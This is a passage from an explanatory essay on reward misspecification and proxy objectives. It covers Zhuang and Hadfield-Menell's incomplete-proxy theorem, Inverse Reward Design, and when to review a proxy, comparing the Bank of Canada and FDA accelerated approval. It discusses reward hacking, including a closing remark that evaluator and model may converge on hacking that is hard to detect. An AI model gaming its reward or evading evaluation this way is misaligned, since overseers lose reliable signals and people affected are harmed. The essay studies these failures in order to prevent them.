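as the true objective. The more there is of either attribute, the less an extra unit is worth. Start at $a = -2$ and $k = 2$, where $V$ is −7.5. If the proxy is revenue alone, $V$ first improves to −2 when both attributes are zero. It is back to −7.5 when revenue reaches 2, and at $a = 5$ and $k = -5$ it has fallen to −148.

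If well-being can't fall below −2, the machine has to stop at $a = 2$ and leaves the person no worse off than at the start. The theorem allows for this. For any level of the true objective, however bad, fully optimising the incomplete proxy will end at or below that level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem holds for every incomplete proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, provided that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Attributes with diminishing returns, as in the example, meet this condition under some further assumptions. The theorem is true because, even from the state with the highest proxy value that is still acceptable to the person, the machine can lower an omitted attribute a little and use what it frees to raise the proxy. The proxy's best state must therefore lie outside the acceptable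 set.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person review the machine at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the machine off. Without further assumptions, these reviews don't help, because the machine might destroy a large amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first one. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off at once.

The result improves if the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as its gain on the proxy requires. The person should then include in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most, measured by how much an extra unit is worth relative to the resources it uses. Near the starting point, any gain on this proxy is also a gain on the true objective. If the machine can't leave that neighbourhood before the next review, regular updating guarantees improvement.

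At the start of the example, an extra unit of revenue is worth 7.4 and an extra unit of well-being 0.14, so revenue is the right proxy. If revenue rises by one unit a week, both attributes are at zero after two weeks, which is the best state and the right time for a review. If the review comes after five weeks, $V$ has already fallen to −20, much worse than at the start. If the machine works twice as fast, it needs reviews twice as often.

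The guarantee holds only if the person knows how much the omitted attributes matter now. But designers often omit an attribute because they can't measure it, as with community well-being. Frequent reviews of revenue alone would not reveal the damage. An alternative in the same work avoids the problem by forbidding the machine to change any omitted attribute, but this is very hard to enforce when nobody has a list of them.

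### Inverse reward design

A system could also treat its proxy as uncertain from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true reward, and interpret that evidence in light of where the designer expected the reward to be used.

Suppose an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She prefers dirt to grass and never thinks of lava. If the robot later meets lava, her reward is not a reliable guide to what she would want, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

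Let $w$ be the weights that the true reward puts on each kind of terrain, and $\tilde w$ the weights the engineer wrote. The model assumes that she probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses in training when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is how good the engineer is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find which true rewards are plausible. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward she wrote. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about the true weight on lava, so the robot stays as uncertain about it as before.

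A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still cross it. Suppose the robot loses 3 points for time on a short route across lava and 5 on a safe route, and crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points. The lava is worth zero on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each route by its worst plausible reward. The short route then scores −13 and the safe one −5, so the robot takes the safe route.

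In tests on small simulated maps, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This was true even when it had only raw sensor readings and the designer had given it no direct way to recognise lava. The task was harder when the reward depended on the output of a terrain-classifying program, because the program could misclassify lava as the target.

With worst-case planning, the robot's choice also depends on where each reward's zero point is set. Suppose two rewards are plausible. Option A scores 5 under one and 3 under the other, and option B scores 1 and 4. The worst scores are 3 and 1, so the robot picks A. If both options are instead measured relative to B, A scores 4 and −1 and B scores zero under both, so the robot picks B. Subtracting the same amount from both options under each reward changed the choice, which would not happen for a robot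 that maximises the average. The researchers therefore had to choose a reference point, and they got the best results with the robot's average experience in training.

The main drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore suggest that it ask the designer when it is unsure. The method also works only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates, which is easy to arrange when the reward covers four kinds of terrain but very hard when it has to describe a helpful conversation.

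*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several written rewards. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that has to work in all of them, and the method infers a single true reward from these. It treats the designer's mistakes in different environments as independent, so it will not correct a misconception that affects the rewards for all the environments.

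### Timetables, triggers and judgement

A controller can review its proxy on fixed dates, when a number crosses a limit, or whenever it thinks a review is necessary. Canada reviews its framework every five years, so if a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for the next review is two and a half years. With weekly retraining, it is three and a half days. Fixed dates make it harder to put off an awkward review or to call one at a convenient moment, but the interval has to suit how quickly the proxy can fail.

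A numerical trigger prompts a correction in response to the fault itself. Bai and colleagues used a method that could supply such a trigger without new human judgements. They split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimised a language model against only one of them. The two reward models' scores agreed early in training but eventually diverged in every run, with the reward model not used for optimisation giving lower scores. A developer could retrain when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold. This trigger would miss any fault present in both halves of the data, such as a preference for broken links.

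People can also weaken a trigger once it has consequences. If a gap of 0.5 points for a year forces a central bank to replace its core measure, staff who want to keep the measure have a reason to find an adjustment that brings the gap down to 0.4.

A controller that relies on judgement can use evidence that no rule anticipated. The Bank of Canada dropped CPI-common in 2022, between two renewals, because it understood why the revisions had become so large. But OpenAI also used judgement when it set aside its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Combining a timetable with a trigger gives some protection against this, especially if the controller has to publish its reasons for not acting after the trigger is met.

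Who decides may matter more than the form of the rule. The Bank of Canada can change its core measures alone but needs the government's agreement to change the target. An AI developer typically chooses the reward, runs most of the tests and decides whether to act on the results, so nobody else has to agree at any stage.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

Since 1992, US regulations have allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint, a proxy that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company normally has to run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

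In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, for advanced breast cancer under this rule because it delayed the growth of tumours. In later trials the delay was shorter and survival did not improve. The FDA revoked the approval for breast cancer in 2011, but the drug stayed on the market for other cancers.

Withdrawal can take much longer. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a confirmatory trial showed no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the FDA did not withdraw the drug until April 2023. A company can sell its drug while the trial continues, so it has little reason to hurry. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor also have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. A law passed in December 2022 simplifies withdrawal and lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before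 it grants approval.

The rule's strength is that everyone knows from the start which audit measure will settle the matter and who can act on the result. A developer could adopt a new reward signal on similar terms, by naming in advance the audit and the result that would remove it. One confirmatory test would not be enough, though, because a language model, unlike a drug, changes with every round of training, and a reward signal that passed one audit may fail a later one.

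### The cost of switching

Even a justified switch can damage trust. BNN Bloomberg quotes Macklem as saying that the Bank of Canada had wanted to be transparent about inflation pressures, but that "we weren’t as clear as we hoped". People who see the measures change may conclude that the target will change too. If they then expect higher inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, the switch makes the objective harder to reach. Raising the set point for core inflation to 2.4% is especially easy to misread, because it looks like a new inflation target.

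A switch can also change the reading when nothing in the economy has changed. In September 2025, CPI-trim was 3.1% and CPIX was 2.8%. If the Bank had moved from CPI-trim to CPIX that month, its main core measure would have fallen by 0.3 points because of the switch alone. Publishing both measures for a year or two before and after a switch lets outsiders separate its effect from real changes in inflation. It also gives the controller some evidence about whether the new measure is better.

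Developers have less trouble with public expectations, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if they keep updating the evaluator and the trained model together, the two may converge on a form of hacking that is harder to detect.
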